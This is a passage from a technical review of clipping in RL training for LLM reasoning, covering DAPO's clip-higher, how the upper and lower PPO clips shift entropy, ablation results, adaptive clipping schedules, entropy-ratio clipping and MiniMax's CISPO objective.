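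DAPO makes 16 updates per batch, so clipping can take effect often. Responses can be up to 20,480 tokens long. The team dropped the penalty for distance from a reference model, reasoning that a model learning to write long solutions has to move far from its starting point anyway.

### Why the upper bound restrains rare tokens most

An upper bound on the ratio allows every token the same percentage increase in probability, which is a tiny absolute increase for a rare token. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that had probability 0.01 when the model generated it loses its gradient above 0.012. A token that started at 0.9 would have to exceed 1.08, which is impossible, so the upper bound never affects it or any other token that starts above $1/1.2 \approx 0.83$. Likely tokens can therefore keep becoming more likely, while clipping restricts increases for unlikely alternatives.

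The softmax function makes this imbalance larger. Suppose an update raises a token's logit by 0.2. If the token's probability was 0.01, it rises to about 0.0122, a ratio of 1.22, which exceeds the standard bound. If its probability was 0.9, it rises to 0.917, a ratio of only 1.02. With the upper bound at 1.28, the rare token would still receive a gradient.

To see how much the bound might slow learning, suppose each batch could raise a token exactly to the bound and no further. Going from probability 0.01 to 0.5 would then take

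$$n = \frac{\ln(0.5/0.01)}{\ln(1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})}$$

batches, rounded up. That is 22 batches at $\varepsilon_{\text{high}} = 0.2$ and 16 at 0.28.

Real training can be faster than this because the clip doesn't cap the ratio, as Lian also points out in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025). It can be slower because the optimizer can reinforce the token only in groups where the model has sampled it, and at first those are few. The same prompt also comes up only about once in 33 batches, given roughly 17,000 problems and 512 prompts per batch. Much of any rise in the token's probability must therefore come from updates on similar tokens in other problems, and the clip on this token doesn't limit those updates.

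As direct evidence, DAPO reports that the mean probability of tokens clipped at the upper bound stayed below 0.2. This fits the argument but is fairly weak support for it, because the softmax arithmetic would produce a low average in almost any run. The measurement also doesn't show how many tokens lose their gradients or whether those tokens matter.

In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined which tokens were clipped. With the upper bound at 1.2, these were mostly connectives such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which often open a new step in the reasoning. At 1.28, far fewer tokens were clipped, mainly common function words and commas. This is some evidence that the standard bound interferes at points where a solution could branch.

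Clip-higher raises entropy because the extra positive-advantage updates it allows go to rare tokens. Most of these tokens have probabilities below $e^{-\mathcal{H}}$, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the next-token entropy, and raising the logit of a token below this threshold flattens the distribution. A token with probability 0.2 is below the threshold whenever the entropy is under 1.6 nats. Park and colleagues prove that the upper clip lowers entropy.

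Lowering the lower bound as well would have the opposite effect on rare tokens in wrong responses. With the lower bound at 0.8, such a token loses its gradient when its probability falls from 0.01 to 0.008, which protects it from further suppression in that batch. The *DAPO* team did not change this bound because they expected a lower one to drive the probabilities of these tokens towards zero and shrink the range of responses that the model could sample. Jin and colleagues' experiment with a lower bound of 0.72 is consistent with this, although its final entropy was only slightly below plain GRPO's.

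### What the ablation credits to clip-higher

The full recipe took the 32B model from 30% to 50% on AIME 2024. The team added the changes one after another and reported the average over 32 tries at each stage:

| Configuration | AIME 2024 (%) | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| + Overlong filtering | 36 | +6 |
| + Clip-higher | 38 | +2 |
| + Soft overlong punishment | 41 | +3 |
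| + Token-level loss | 42 | +1 |
| + Dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 | +8 |

Clip-higher accounts for 2 of the 20 points, or a little over half a problem on a 30-problem test. The table has one score per row and no error range, so it is poor evidence that clip-higher raised accuracy at all. The evidence that clip-higher raised entropy is much better, since the entropy curves with and without it separate clearly.

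Two of the larger gains come from how the system treats very long responses. By default, a response cut off at the length limit is penalized even if its reasoning was sound. Overlong filtering removes these responses from the loss. The soft punishment subtracts from the reward an amount that grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5 instead of 1.

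The token-level loss also deals with long responses. Plain GRPO averages over the tokens of each response and then over responses, so a token in a 10,000-token response has a tenth of the weight of one in a 1,000-token response. DAPO averages over all tokens in the group at once. If the group has $N$ tokens in total, and $L_{i,t}$ is again the clipped term for one token, now with separate bounds $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ and $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$, the objective for the group is

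$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,t} L_{i,t}$$

The team adopted the token-level loss because very long responses often contained gibberish and repetition, which the old averaging barely penalized. Entropy and length were both rising in an unhealthy way. DAPO therefore raises entropy with the higher clipping bound but uses the token-level loss to limit this unhealthy kind of rise. The token-level loss added only a point of accuracy, but the team kept it for stability.

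Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain. It discards every prompt whose 16 responses are all right or all wrong, and keeps generating until prompts with mixed results fill the batch. More prompts are discarded as the model improves, because a model that solves a problem 90% of the time gets all 16 responses right in about 19% of groups, and one that solves it 99% of the time does so in about 85%. Filling the batch takes extra generation, but the team found that the model needed fewer steps and converged sooner overall.

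Because the additions are cumulative, each gain depends on what was already in place. Clip-higher may have contributed to the 8 points credited to dynamic sampling, because in a model whose entropy has collapsed, most groups would have uniform rewards and the sampler would have to discard them. Clip-higher's gain might have been larger or smaller than 2 points if the team had added it last. Removing one change at a time from the finished recipe would have revealed more about the effect of each.

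Not every study has reproduced the 8-point gain. Lian trained models on Countdown, a number game, and tested them on general reasoning benchmarks. The best results came from DAPO with dynamic sampling switched off. Jin and colleagues found that full DAPO was no more accurate on mathematics than GRPO with clip-higher alone.

### Which models benefited

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, came close to running the missing ablation. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO's recommended settings and varied only the upper bound. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was as follows:

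| $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 32.3 |
| 0.22 | 34.9 |
| 0.24 | 34.2 |
| 0.26 | 40.6 |
| 0.28 | 39.7 |

With the rest of the recipe in place, clip-higher added about 7 points. Wu and colleagues call the effect of tuning this bound marginal, which is hard to reconcile with their own numbers. They mainly object that no setting removed a plateau late in training.

Liu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with the same base model. They tested base and aligned versions of Qwen3 at 4 and 8 billion parameters. The aligned versions had been trained further after pretraining. On the base models, raising the upper bound hardly changed entropy and reduced accuracy. On the aligned models, it slowed the fall in entropy and consistently improved accuracy, although reinforcement learning had raised those models' accuracy by only about 2% in the baseline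 runs.

The training schedule probably explains much of the disagreement over base models. Liu and colleagues' settings imply about one update per batch, compared with 16 in the original DAPO setup. With so few updates, ratios stay close to 1 and hardly any token reaches either bound. The clip acted on only about 0.3% of tokens in their base models, so moving the bound could have little effect. Their result suggests that clip-higher may not help in similar runs, but it is weak evidence about runs with many off-policy updates.

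The schedule doesn't explain why the aligned models benefited. Liu and colleagues suggest it is because stronger models have better alternatives to explore. The best $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ also depended on model size, with the 4B aligned model improving up to 0.32, the highest value they tried, and the 8B model doing best at 0.28. On base models, they outperformed DAPO without clip-higher, using only a different advantage normalization and the token-level loss.

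The benefit can vary by benchmark even within one model. The one-point drop that Jin and colleagues measured for clip-higher on Qwen2.5-Math-7B came almost entirely from the AMC 2023 competition problems, where mean accuracy fell from 75.4% to 67.6%. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points on AIME 2024 and 1.0 point on AIME 2025, but fell from 12.4% to 5.9% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) also reports mixed results, with clip-higher behind ordinary clipping on one average (18.1 to 20.2) and slightly ahead on another (35.4 to 34.5).

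The effect on entropy has been easier to reproduce than the effect on accuracy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of prolonged training, used clip-higher with dynamic sampling and reports that it helped retain entropy. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports that entropy rose gradually over 200 steps of DAPO on Qwen3-14B-Base instead of settling near zero.

Clip-higher does not always prevent entropy collapse. *DCPO* (2025), which proposes a competing clipping rule, reports that entropy rose under DAPO on some models but declined on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B much as it did under GRPO. In the search agent that Verma trained, clip-higher only postponed the collapse. Entropy can look stable for a few hundred steps and then fall, so a short test may miss the collapse.

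A delayed collapse is consistent with how clip-higher works. The rule restores gradients for some rare tokens in good responses, but the covariance between probability and advantage still pushes entropy down. Entropy rises or falls depending on which effect is stronger, and a fixed upper bound of 1.28 cannot guarantee that the two balance for every model and dataset.

### When entropy rises too far

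*DAPO* reports that a slow upward trend in entropy helped, but warns that very high entropy often comes with gibberish and repetition. A sweep in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) shows that a raised upper bound can lead to very high entropy. Entropy fell early in training at every bound, then rebounded and kept growing with the larger bounds but continued to decay with the small ones. Accuracy suffered at both extremes. The paper's explanation is that an overly random policy seldom samples a line of reasoning good enough to learn from.

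Wu and colleagues tracked one such rise in their DAPO run on Qwen3-8B-Base. Entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80, and accuracy rose with it. After step 100, entropy remained high and erratic while accuracy levelled off. The model's most uncertain tokens had also changed. Early on they included varied words such as "wait" and "perhaps", but by step 80 they were mostly formulaic ones such as "so" and "let", and high entropy no longer indicated that the model was trying different approaches.

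Clip-higher may not be the cause of the plateau, since Wu and colleagues saw a similar one without it when entropy was low. They attribute the plateau to the advantages. Most of the growth in entropy came from responses with negative advantages, which the upper clip does not directly affect. To reduce this growth, they replaced the group's mean reward with its 40th percentile when computing advantages. On problems that the model solves at most 60% of the time, that percentile is 0, so wrong responses have zero advantage and only right ones contribute. On easier problems it is 1, so only wrong responses contribute.

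With the upper bound still at 1.28, this change raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 39.7% to 48.2%. The gain on AIME 2025 was smaller, from 32.7% to 34.9%, and pass@16 on AIME 2024 barely changed. When the two halves of the change were tested separately, most of the benefit at $\varepsilon_{\text{high}} = 0.28$ came from ignoring wrong responses on hard problems, while ignoring correct responses on easy problems mattered more at 0.20. This suggests that raising the bound had shifted the risk from too little entropy to too much.

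The upward drift in entropy is more dangerous when the arithmetic is less precise. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* reports that Qwen3-14B-Base trained with DAPO reached 50.9% on AIME 2024 with 16-bit numbers throughout. Accuracy fell to 47.4% when only response generation used 8-bit numbers, and to between 35.7% and 41.6% when training used them too, depending on how the numbers were scaled. The paper links this drop to sudden surges in entropy, which it argues are more likely because DAPO's entropy is already rising. Recalibrating the clipping bounds for 8-bit training kept entropy close to that of the 16-bit run and brought accuracy back to between 46.5% and 47.9%.

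The upper clipping bound can also adjust to entropy during training. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) describes a version of GRPO that records the model's entropy at the start and sets two thresholds as multiples of it. If entropy falls below the lower threshold, the rule loosens the upper bound so that training on good responses can raise the probability of rare tokens further. If entropy exceeds the upper threshold, which changes during training, the rule restricts increases in probability.

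## How the upper and lower bounds each change entropy

Clipping at the upper bound, which acts on good responses, usually lowers entropy, while clipping at the lower bound, which acts on bad ones, usually raises it. Park and colleagues derived both effects mathematically, then measured them by switching off each clip in turn. Their results help explain why clip-higher raises entropy. The lower bound, which *DAPO* left at 0.8, is therefore a second way to control entropy.

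### Splitting the entropy change into three parts

A token with importance ratio $r$ and advantage $A$ contributes $rA$ to the unclipped objective, so the slope with respect to $r$ is $A$. Clipping sets this slope to zero for a positive-advantage token above the upper bound and for a negative-advantage token below the lower bound. Subtracting $\max(A,0)$ from the slope in the first case, or adding $\max(-A,0)$ in the second, also gives zero. Clipping an update is therefore equivalent to making the full update and adding a correction that cancels it, and each of the two corrections has its own effect on entropy.

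The result is simplest for the natural policy gradient, one of two algorithms that Park and colleagues analyzed. Define the excess surprise of a token $a$ as

$$u(a) = -\log \pi(a) - \mathcal{H}$$

This is positive for tokens with probability below $e^{-\mathcal{H}}$, negative for more common ones, and zero on average. To first order, the change in entropy at a given point in the text is

$$\Delta\mathcal{H} \approx c\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[A\,u] + p\,\mathbb{E}[\max(-A,0)\,u \mid \text{below}] - q\,\mathbb{E}[\max(A,0)\,u \mid \text{above}]\Big)$$

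The constant $c$ is the learning rate times how often responses pass through that point. The current policy puts total probability $p$ on tokens below the lower bound and $q$ on tokens above the upper one. The first term is the effect of the rewards and equals minus the covariance between log-probability and advantage. The second term comes from the lower clip and the third from the upper clip.

If the clipped tokens are rare, $u$ is positive in both clip terms, so the lower clip raises entropy and the upper clip lowers it. Both effects occur because giving a rare token more probability flattens the distribution.

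For common tokens, each bound has the opposite effect on entropy. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and earlier updates have raised the first to 0.73. Its ratio is now 1.22, which exceeds the standard upper bound, so clipping removes its gradient. Raising the probability further would have made the choice more one-sided, so here the upper clip keeps entropy higher than it would otherwise be.

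The analysis of the ordinary policy gradient has the same three parts, with each token's excess surprise weighted by its probability.

### Why the signs depend on a dominant token

Language models are usually in the first situation because at most points in a text one token is far more probable than the rest. Suppose the top token has probability 0.95 and five others have 0.01 each. Entropy is then 0.28 nats, and the threshold $e^{-\mathcal{H}}$ is about 0.76. The top token cannot exceed the upper bound, since 1.2 times 0.95 is more than 1. It would cross the lower bound only if its probability fell below 0.8 times 0.95, which is 0.76. The other five would then have to grow from a combined 0.05 to more than 0.24 within one batch. The clips therefore act almost entirely on the 1% tokens, which are far below the threshold.

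Park and colleagues measured how common such positions are by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The table gives the share of token positions at which the top token's probability reached each level:

| Training step | At least 0.7 | At least 0.9 | At least 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 78% | 63% |
| 120 | 95% | 89% | 80% |
| 240 | 96% | 91% | 84% |
| 360 | 97% | 92% | 86% |

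Larger models look similar before any reinforcement learning. Across five benchmarks, the top token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 85% to 92% of positions for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and at 66% to 82% for Llama3-70B-Instruct.

The formal proof requires a top token probability that depends on vocabulary size and is about 0.987 for 150,000 tokens. The 0.99 column is therefore a better guide than the 0.9 column to how often the theorem applies, from 63% of positions before training to 86% late in training. The proof covers only a single update on one sampled token, which must be the dominant one. It does not cover a rare token whose own update pushes it past a bound, although the same reasoning applies while the token remains rare.

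As a control, the researchers trained a Qwen2.5-1.5B model with random initial weights, whose next-token distribution is nearly uniform. They narrowed the bounds to 0.02 because the standard setting almost never clipped anything. Entropy varied by about 0.00005 nats over 30 passes through the data, whether both clips were active or only one. This agrees with the theory but is a weak test of it, because a uniform distribution has the highest possible entropy, and near that maximum any small update, clipped or not, leaves entropy almost unchanged.

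### Random rewards and the effect of clipping alone

In ordinary training, the effect of the rewards on entropy hides the effects of the clips. Park and colleagues removed the reward effect by giving each response a random reward of 0 or 1. The advantage is then independent of the token's probability, so the reward term is zero to first order and only the clip terms remain.

With both bounds at 0.2, the entropy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell even though the rewards were random. Tightening the upper bound made entropy fall more, and tightening the lower bound made it rise. Removing only the upper bound also made it rise. These results are averages over three runs, and the directions stayed the same when the researchers added a small penalty for distance from a reference model. Entropy also fell under symmetric clipping in small Llama and OLMo models, and when the random rewards came from other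 distributions.

With symmetric bounds of 0.8 and 1.2, the upper clip should have a larger effect than the lower clip. A rare token reaches a ratio of 1.2 after its logit rises by about 0.18, but reaches 0.8 only after its logit falls by about 0.22. The gradient is also proportional to the ratio, so a token just above 1.2 loses an update about one and a half times as large as a token just below 0.8 with an advantage of the same size.

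### The two clips in ordinary training

Like the covariance derivation, this one treats every logit as a separate parameter. It also assumes a simplified optimizer, whereas real training usually uses AdamW, which carries running averages of past gradients between steps. To test the predicted signs of the entropy changes under these conditions, Park and colleagues took saved versions of Qwen2.5-3B and made one update with true rewards. They then made four copies of the entire training state. The second update used no clipping in one copy, only the lower clip in another, only the upper clip in the third and both clips in the fourth. The data, random seed and everything else were identical.

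The researchers repeated this for 18 combinations of checkpoint and batch, covering 1,152 responses. On average, the lower clip raised entropy by 0.0005 nats with the upper clip off and 0.0006 with it on. The upper clip lowered entropy by 0.0016 nats with the lower clip off and 0.0015 with it on. Together, the two clips lowered entropy by about 0.0009 nats in one update. If the other updates had the same effect, clipping would lower entropy by about 0.014 nats over the 15 off-policy updates on each batch in the researchers' main setup, enough to matter over a long run. The study gives no error range for these averages, but the design is strong because only the clipping rule differs between the copies.

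Entropy moved in the same directions in full training runs with true rewards. In both Qwen and Llama models, removing the upper clip left entropy higher than in the baseline, and removing the lower clip left it lower. Jin and colleagues tested other bounds and also found that tightening the lower bound or loosening the upper one left their model with more entropy.

With only the lower clip active, entropy rose during training on random rewards but still fell during training on true rewards. The reward term outweighed the clip's upward effect on entropy. This fits Xu and colleagues' on-policy runs, in which entropy collapsed although clipping never took effect. The upper clip speeds up a fall that the rewards would cause anyway.

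### More problems solved, but no better single answers

To see what the extra entropy was worth, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the *DAPO* problems with each clip removed in turn. The scores below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks, with the standard deviation across three runs:

| Setting | Pass@32 (%) | Mean@32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both bounds at 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 |
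| No lower clip | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 |
| No upper clip | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 |

Removing the upper clip raised pass@32 by 5 points and did not change mean@32. Most of the gain came from AIME 2024, where pass@32 rose from 26.3% to 38.2%. On MATH500, pass@32 fell slightly, with a standard deviation of 11 points across runs. A spread that wide on a 500-problem test suggests that at least one run went badly wrong. With three runs per setting, the gain in pass@32 is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

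In a second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 15 combinations of bounds, with $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ between 0.2 and 0.3 and $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ between 0.1 and 0.3, and tested each resulting model on GSM8K. Final entropy correlated strongly with pass@32 by four statistical measures, but had no clear relationship with mean@32.

Wider coverage can leave average accuracy nearly unchanged because pass@32 counts a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeds. If a model gains 5 percentage points of pass@32 from problems it now solves once in 32 attempts, those successes add only $5/32 \approx 0.16$ points to mean@32. The extra variety is useful when a program can check many attempts and select a correct one, as in code with test cases, but a user who asks for only one answer would hardly notice it.

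Park and colleagues attribute the higher pass@32 to exploration, but some of it may come from how they sampled. They tested every model only at a temperature of 1, and a model with low entropy might recover part of its lost coverage at a higher temperature.

Tightening the lower bound to preserve entropy is also risky, because a small change could make training unstable. Entropy stayed under control at $\varepsilon_{\text{low}} = 0.15$ but exploded at 0.1 with each of the three upper bounds the researchers used. They suggest that training has a stable and an unstable regime, and that the boundary between them depends on both bounds.

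### Does lower entropy explain gains from random rewards?

*Exploration vs Exploitation* describes similar experiments with random rewards, mostly on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Entropy fell steadily with clipping at 0.2 and rose without it. In both studies, therefore, standard clipping lowered entropy even when rewards carried no information. Only Park and colleagues separate the upper and lower clips, because the theory in *Exploration vs Exploitation* covers just the upper one.

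That theory does explain why entropy can rise without clipping, which Park and colleagues leave unexplained. The first-order reward term is zero under random rewards, so the change in entropy depends on the second-order term. The sign of that term depends on how uneven the distribution already is. With two possible answers, expected entropy rises if the more probable answer has a probability above 0.824 and falls if its probability is below that.

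To see why, suppose one of two answers has probability 0.01, which gives an entropy of 0.056 nats. Raising its logit by 1 increases entropy to 0.123, while lowering it by 1 reduces entropy to 0.024. These average 0.074, which is higher than the starting entropy. If the two answers are equally likely at the start, changing the logit in either direction reduces entropy.

To check whether real distributions are uneven enough, the researchers sampled 64 responses to each of 500 training problems and estimated the second-order term. For 358 of the problems, it had the sign that makes entropy rise. Across the two studies, an uneven distribution makes unclipped random updates add entropy and the upper clip remove it.

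The studies differ on what this means for accuracy. Earlier work had found that random rewards can improve the scores of some Qwen models, and Park and colleagues suggest that these rewards work mainly by lowering entropy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* presents evidence against that explanation. In its experiments, accuracy on MATH500 often improved without clipping, as entropy rose, and sometimes declined with clipping, as entropy fell. When the researchers switched to harder training problems from past AIME competitions, some runs improved and others got worse, with or without clipping. They conclude that entropy has no direct causal effect on accuracy. Their evidence at least shows that accuracy can improve without a fall in entropy.

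They also argue that clipping has too little influence to provide a learning signal. It acted on at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the upper clip's correction. But that calculation compares only typical sizes, not directions. Under random rewards, unclipped updates raise a given response's probability as often as they lower it, so they largely cancel over many batches. The upper clip's corrections always reduce the push towards rewarded responses, so they can accumulate. This may be how clipping reversed the trend in entropy while acting on so few tokens.

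The paper's alternative explanation is that models with higher starting accuracy suffer less from random rewards. If $n$ of $G$ responses are correct, random rewards deprive the correct ones of an expected

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

in total reward above the group average. For 16 responses this is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. However, the loss equals everything that accurate rewards would have given the correct responses, which leaves them with no advantage on average. The formula can explain why strong models are more stable under random rewards, but not why they improve.

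Clipping also prevents some failures, so removing the bounds to preserve entropy can ruin an entire training run. Without clipping, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on random rewards rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply.

### Bounds that change during training

If the upper bound can raise entropy and the lower bound can reduce it, a system can adjust both during training. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, designed three schedules for doing this. They first confirmed how different updates affect entropy by applying their clipping changes to one kind of token at a time. Entropy fell when updates made common tokens in good responses more likely or rare tokens in bad responses less likely, and it rose when they made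 rare tokens in good responses more likely or common tokens in bad responses less likely.

Their bounds therefore depend on the token's current probability $p$. Instead of a fixed $\varepsilon$, each bound uses

$$\varepsilon(p) = \alpha p + \beta$$

with $\alpha$ negative, so that rare tokens get more room to move than common ones. With illustrative values of $\alpha = -0.3$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the upper bound would be about 1.40 for a token at probability 0.01 and 1.13 for one at 0.9. A flexible upper bound of this kind raises entropy because it lets rare tokens in good responses gain more. A flexible lower bound reduces entropy because it lets rare tokens in bad responses lose more. It also limits how far an update can suppress a common token, since the probability taken from that token has to go to others that may be no better.

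The schedules differ in when they use each flexible bound:

- Increase-then-decrease starts with the flexible upper bound and returns it gradually to 0.2 by the halfway point. The lower bound then moves from 0.2 to its flexible form.
- Decrease-increase-decrease starts with both bounds at 0.2 and phases in the flexible upper bound during the first half. It keeps that bound and phases in the flexible lower one during the second half.
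- Oscillatory decay, the version that reacts to measured entropy, switches to the flexible upper bound at 20% of the initial entropy. It switches to the flexible lower bound at a ceiling that declines from the initial entropy to that same 20% over the run.

The table gives plain averages of the reported scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
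| GRPO | 51.4 | 46.7 |
| Clip-higher | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| Increase-then-decrease | 56.1 | 47.4 |
| Decrease-increase-decrease | 53.9 | 47.9 |
| Oscillatory decay | 55.1 | 48.4 |

On the mathematics model, the best schedule beat clip-higher by 2.5 points. On the general model, the largest gain over clip-higher was 0.6 points, and increase-then-decrease did slightly worse. The schedules also beat GRPO on Phi-4-14B, a model from another family, where increase-then-decrease averaged 56.4 and GRPO averaged 52.6. That comparison did not include clip-higher, so the gain may not have required a schedule.

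At step 120, the scheduled runs had about the same pass@1 as the others but better pass@k over many tries, much as in Park and colleagues' experiments. Chen and colleagues use the second half of training to turn that variety into better single answers. Training reward was lower than with other methods early on and higher later. Validation accuracy was best when the first phase covered 50% of the run, compared with 30%, 40% and 60%. With a shorter first phase, entropy began to fall before it had peaked, while a longer one left the model to converge too quickly afterwards. Because the switch point is a fraction of the run, a team has to decide the run's length in advance, which is harder when it plans to train for as long as accuracy keeps improving.

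### Limiting the change in the whole distribution

All of these bounds depend on the sampled token's ratio, and the rest of the distribution can change a great deal while that ratio stays close to 1. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four tokens whose probabilities go from 0.85, 0, 0.15 and 0 to 0.82, 0.064, 0.07 and 0.046. If the model sampled the first token, its ratio is 0.96 and the standard rule does not clip it, even though entropy has risen from 0.422 to 0.666 nats.

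Their method adds a second test to the ordinary clip. For each position it computes the entropy ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta \mid s_t)}{\mathcal{H}(\pi_{\text{old}} \mid s_t)}$$

and removes the sampled token's gradient unless $\rho_t$ is between 0.95 and 1.05. In the example the ratio is 1.58, so the token contributes nothing. The test works in both directions, unlike an entropy bonus, which can only push entropy up.

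This second test removed the gradients of about 20% of tokens, compared with 0.02% for the ordinary clip. Most of these tokens were at positions where the model was already nearly certain, often in mathematical notation such as "frac" and "sqrt". Words such as "wait" and "therefore" mostly kept their gradients. Su and colleagues conclude that the method removes noisy updates and preserves exploration. A simpler explanation is that a relative limit of 5% is very tight when entropy is close to zero. If a model gives one token a probability of 99.9% and a second token the remaining 0.1%, raising the second to 0.11% increases entropy by about 9%, which exceeds the limit.

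The researchers added the test to *DAPO* and trained two reasoning models with eight updates per batch. Entropy and gradient size fluctuated less than with *DAPO* alone. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.4% to 55.1% for the 1.5B model and from 65.3% to 66.2% for the 7B model. The 7B model gained most on AIME 2025, from 45.9% to 48.4%, and hardly changed on AIME 2024. The method also did better on the two AIME sets than an entropy bonus or a penalty for distance from the old policy, each tested at two strengths. The results tables list one score per configuration and no spread between runs, so the smaller differences could be noise.

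Entropy is an incomplete measure of how far a distribution has moved. If two tokens swap probabilities, from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, the entropy ratio is exactly 1, even though the model now prefers the other token. The ordinary clip can catch such changes, so it is worth keeping both tests. Like the ordinary clip, the entropy test can remove a gradient but does not reverse a change that other updates have already made. The comparison also restarts with each batch, so slow changes can accumulate. A 5% fall per batch would halve entropy in about 14 batches.

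Su and colleagues also added the entropy test to GPPO, a method that keeps a limited gradient for tokens outside the ordinary clipping range. The 7B model's average accuracy rose from 64.1% to 66.3%, a larger gain than with *DAPO*. In this combination, only the entropy test removed gradients entirely.

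## Clipping the importance weight: CISPO in MiniMax-M1

Clip-higher raises the upper clipping bound on a token's importance ratio, but a token that passes the new bound still loses its whole gradient. CISPO (Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization, where IS stands for importance sampling) keeps every token's gradient and limits only its size. The AI company MiniMax introduced it in *MiniMax-M1* (June 2025), its report on a reasoning model with 456 billion parameters.

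### Why MiniMax dropped token clipping

M1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 45.9 billion of its parameters for each token. Its attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier text, is an unusual hybrid. Standard softmax attention compares every new token with all earlier ones, so the total computation grows with the square of the text's length. Seven of every eight layers in M1 instead use lightning attention, which requires less computation, and the eighth uses softmax attention. At 100,000 generated tokens, M1 needs about a quarter of the computation that DeepSeek-R1 does.

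In early experiments, GRPO failed to make the hybrid model reason at length. MiniMax ran ablations and traced most of the problem to clipping. Words such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha" often mark a point where the model reconsiders its approach, and the base model gave them low probabilities. After the first of the 16 rounds of updates on each batch, these tokens tended to have high ratios, so clipping excluded them from the later rounds. MiniMax found that clip-higher helped too little in this setup.

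A rough calculation shows why a slightly higher bound might not be enough. Suppose a token starts with probability 0.01 and each update raises its logit by 0.06. Its probability ratio exceeds a bound of 1.2 after four updates and 1.28 after five, so clip-higher lets the token contribute to only one more update out of 16. After 15 updates, the ratio would be about 2.4.

However, *DAPO* also made 16 updates per batch and reported good results with clip-higher, so the number of updates can't be the whole explanation. MiniMax found the problem especially severe in its hybrid model but gave no figures from the ablations, so it is hard to judge how much of the problem was specific to that design.

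### The CISPO objective

CISPO goes back to REINFORCE, weights each token by its importance ratio and puts a limit on that weight. If a group's responses have $N$ tokens in total, the objective is

$$J_{\text{CISPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,t}\operatorname{sg}(\hat r_{i,t})\,A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})\right]$$

where the sum runs over all of those tokens and the limited weight is

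$$\hat r_{i,t} = \operatorname{clip}\big(r_{i,t},\ 1-\varepsilon^{\text{IS}}_{\text{low}},\ 1+\varepsilon^{\text{IS}}_{\text{high}}\big)$$

The stop-gradient operator $\operatorname{sg}$ makes the weight a constant in the gradient computation. PPO differentiates the ratio itself, so the gradient disappears when clipping replaces the ratio with a fixed number. CISPO differentiates $\log \pi_\theta$ and uses the clipped ratio only to scale the result. Each token therefore contributes $\hat r_{i,t} A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which does not vanish when the ratio reaches the cap.

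MiniMax set $\varepsilon^{\text{IS}}_{\text{low}}$ so high that the lower bound had no effect, and tuned only the upper bound, whose value it did not publish. The rest of the objective follows *DAPO*, with a token-level loss, dynamic sampling, a penalty for excessive length and no penalty for distance from a reference model.

The report also gives a more general objective that multiplies each token's term by a mask $M_{i,t}$:

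$$M_{i,t} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } A_i > 0 \text{ and } r_{i,t} > 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}} \\ 0 & \text{if } A_i < 0 \text{ and } r_{i,t} < 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The gradient equals PPO's when this mask is applied without a cap on the weight, and the objective becomes CISPO's when the mask is 1 everywhere. The mask's bounds are separate from the cap, so a developer can use both, for example by capping all weights and dropping only the most extreme tokens.

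### Gradient weights under DAPO and CISPO

Yumo Xu (2025), in a blog post on CISPO, explains the difference by looking at how strongly each token affects the update. The table gives the number that multiplies $A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ under DAPO's bounds of 0.8 and 1.28, and under CISPO with an illustrative cap of 5:

| Ratio | DAPO, positive advantage | DAPO, negative advantage | CISPO, either sign |
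|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

CISPO never sets a token's weight to zero, so a "Wait" in a correct solution keeps contributing to the gradient after its probability has risen by 50%. CISPO also caps the weight at 5 when the probability of a token from a wrong response has risen sharply, the one case in which PPO and DAPO leave the weight unlimited.

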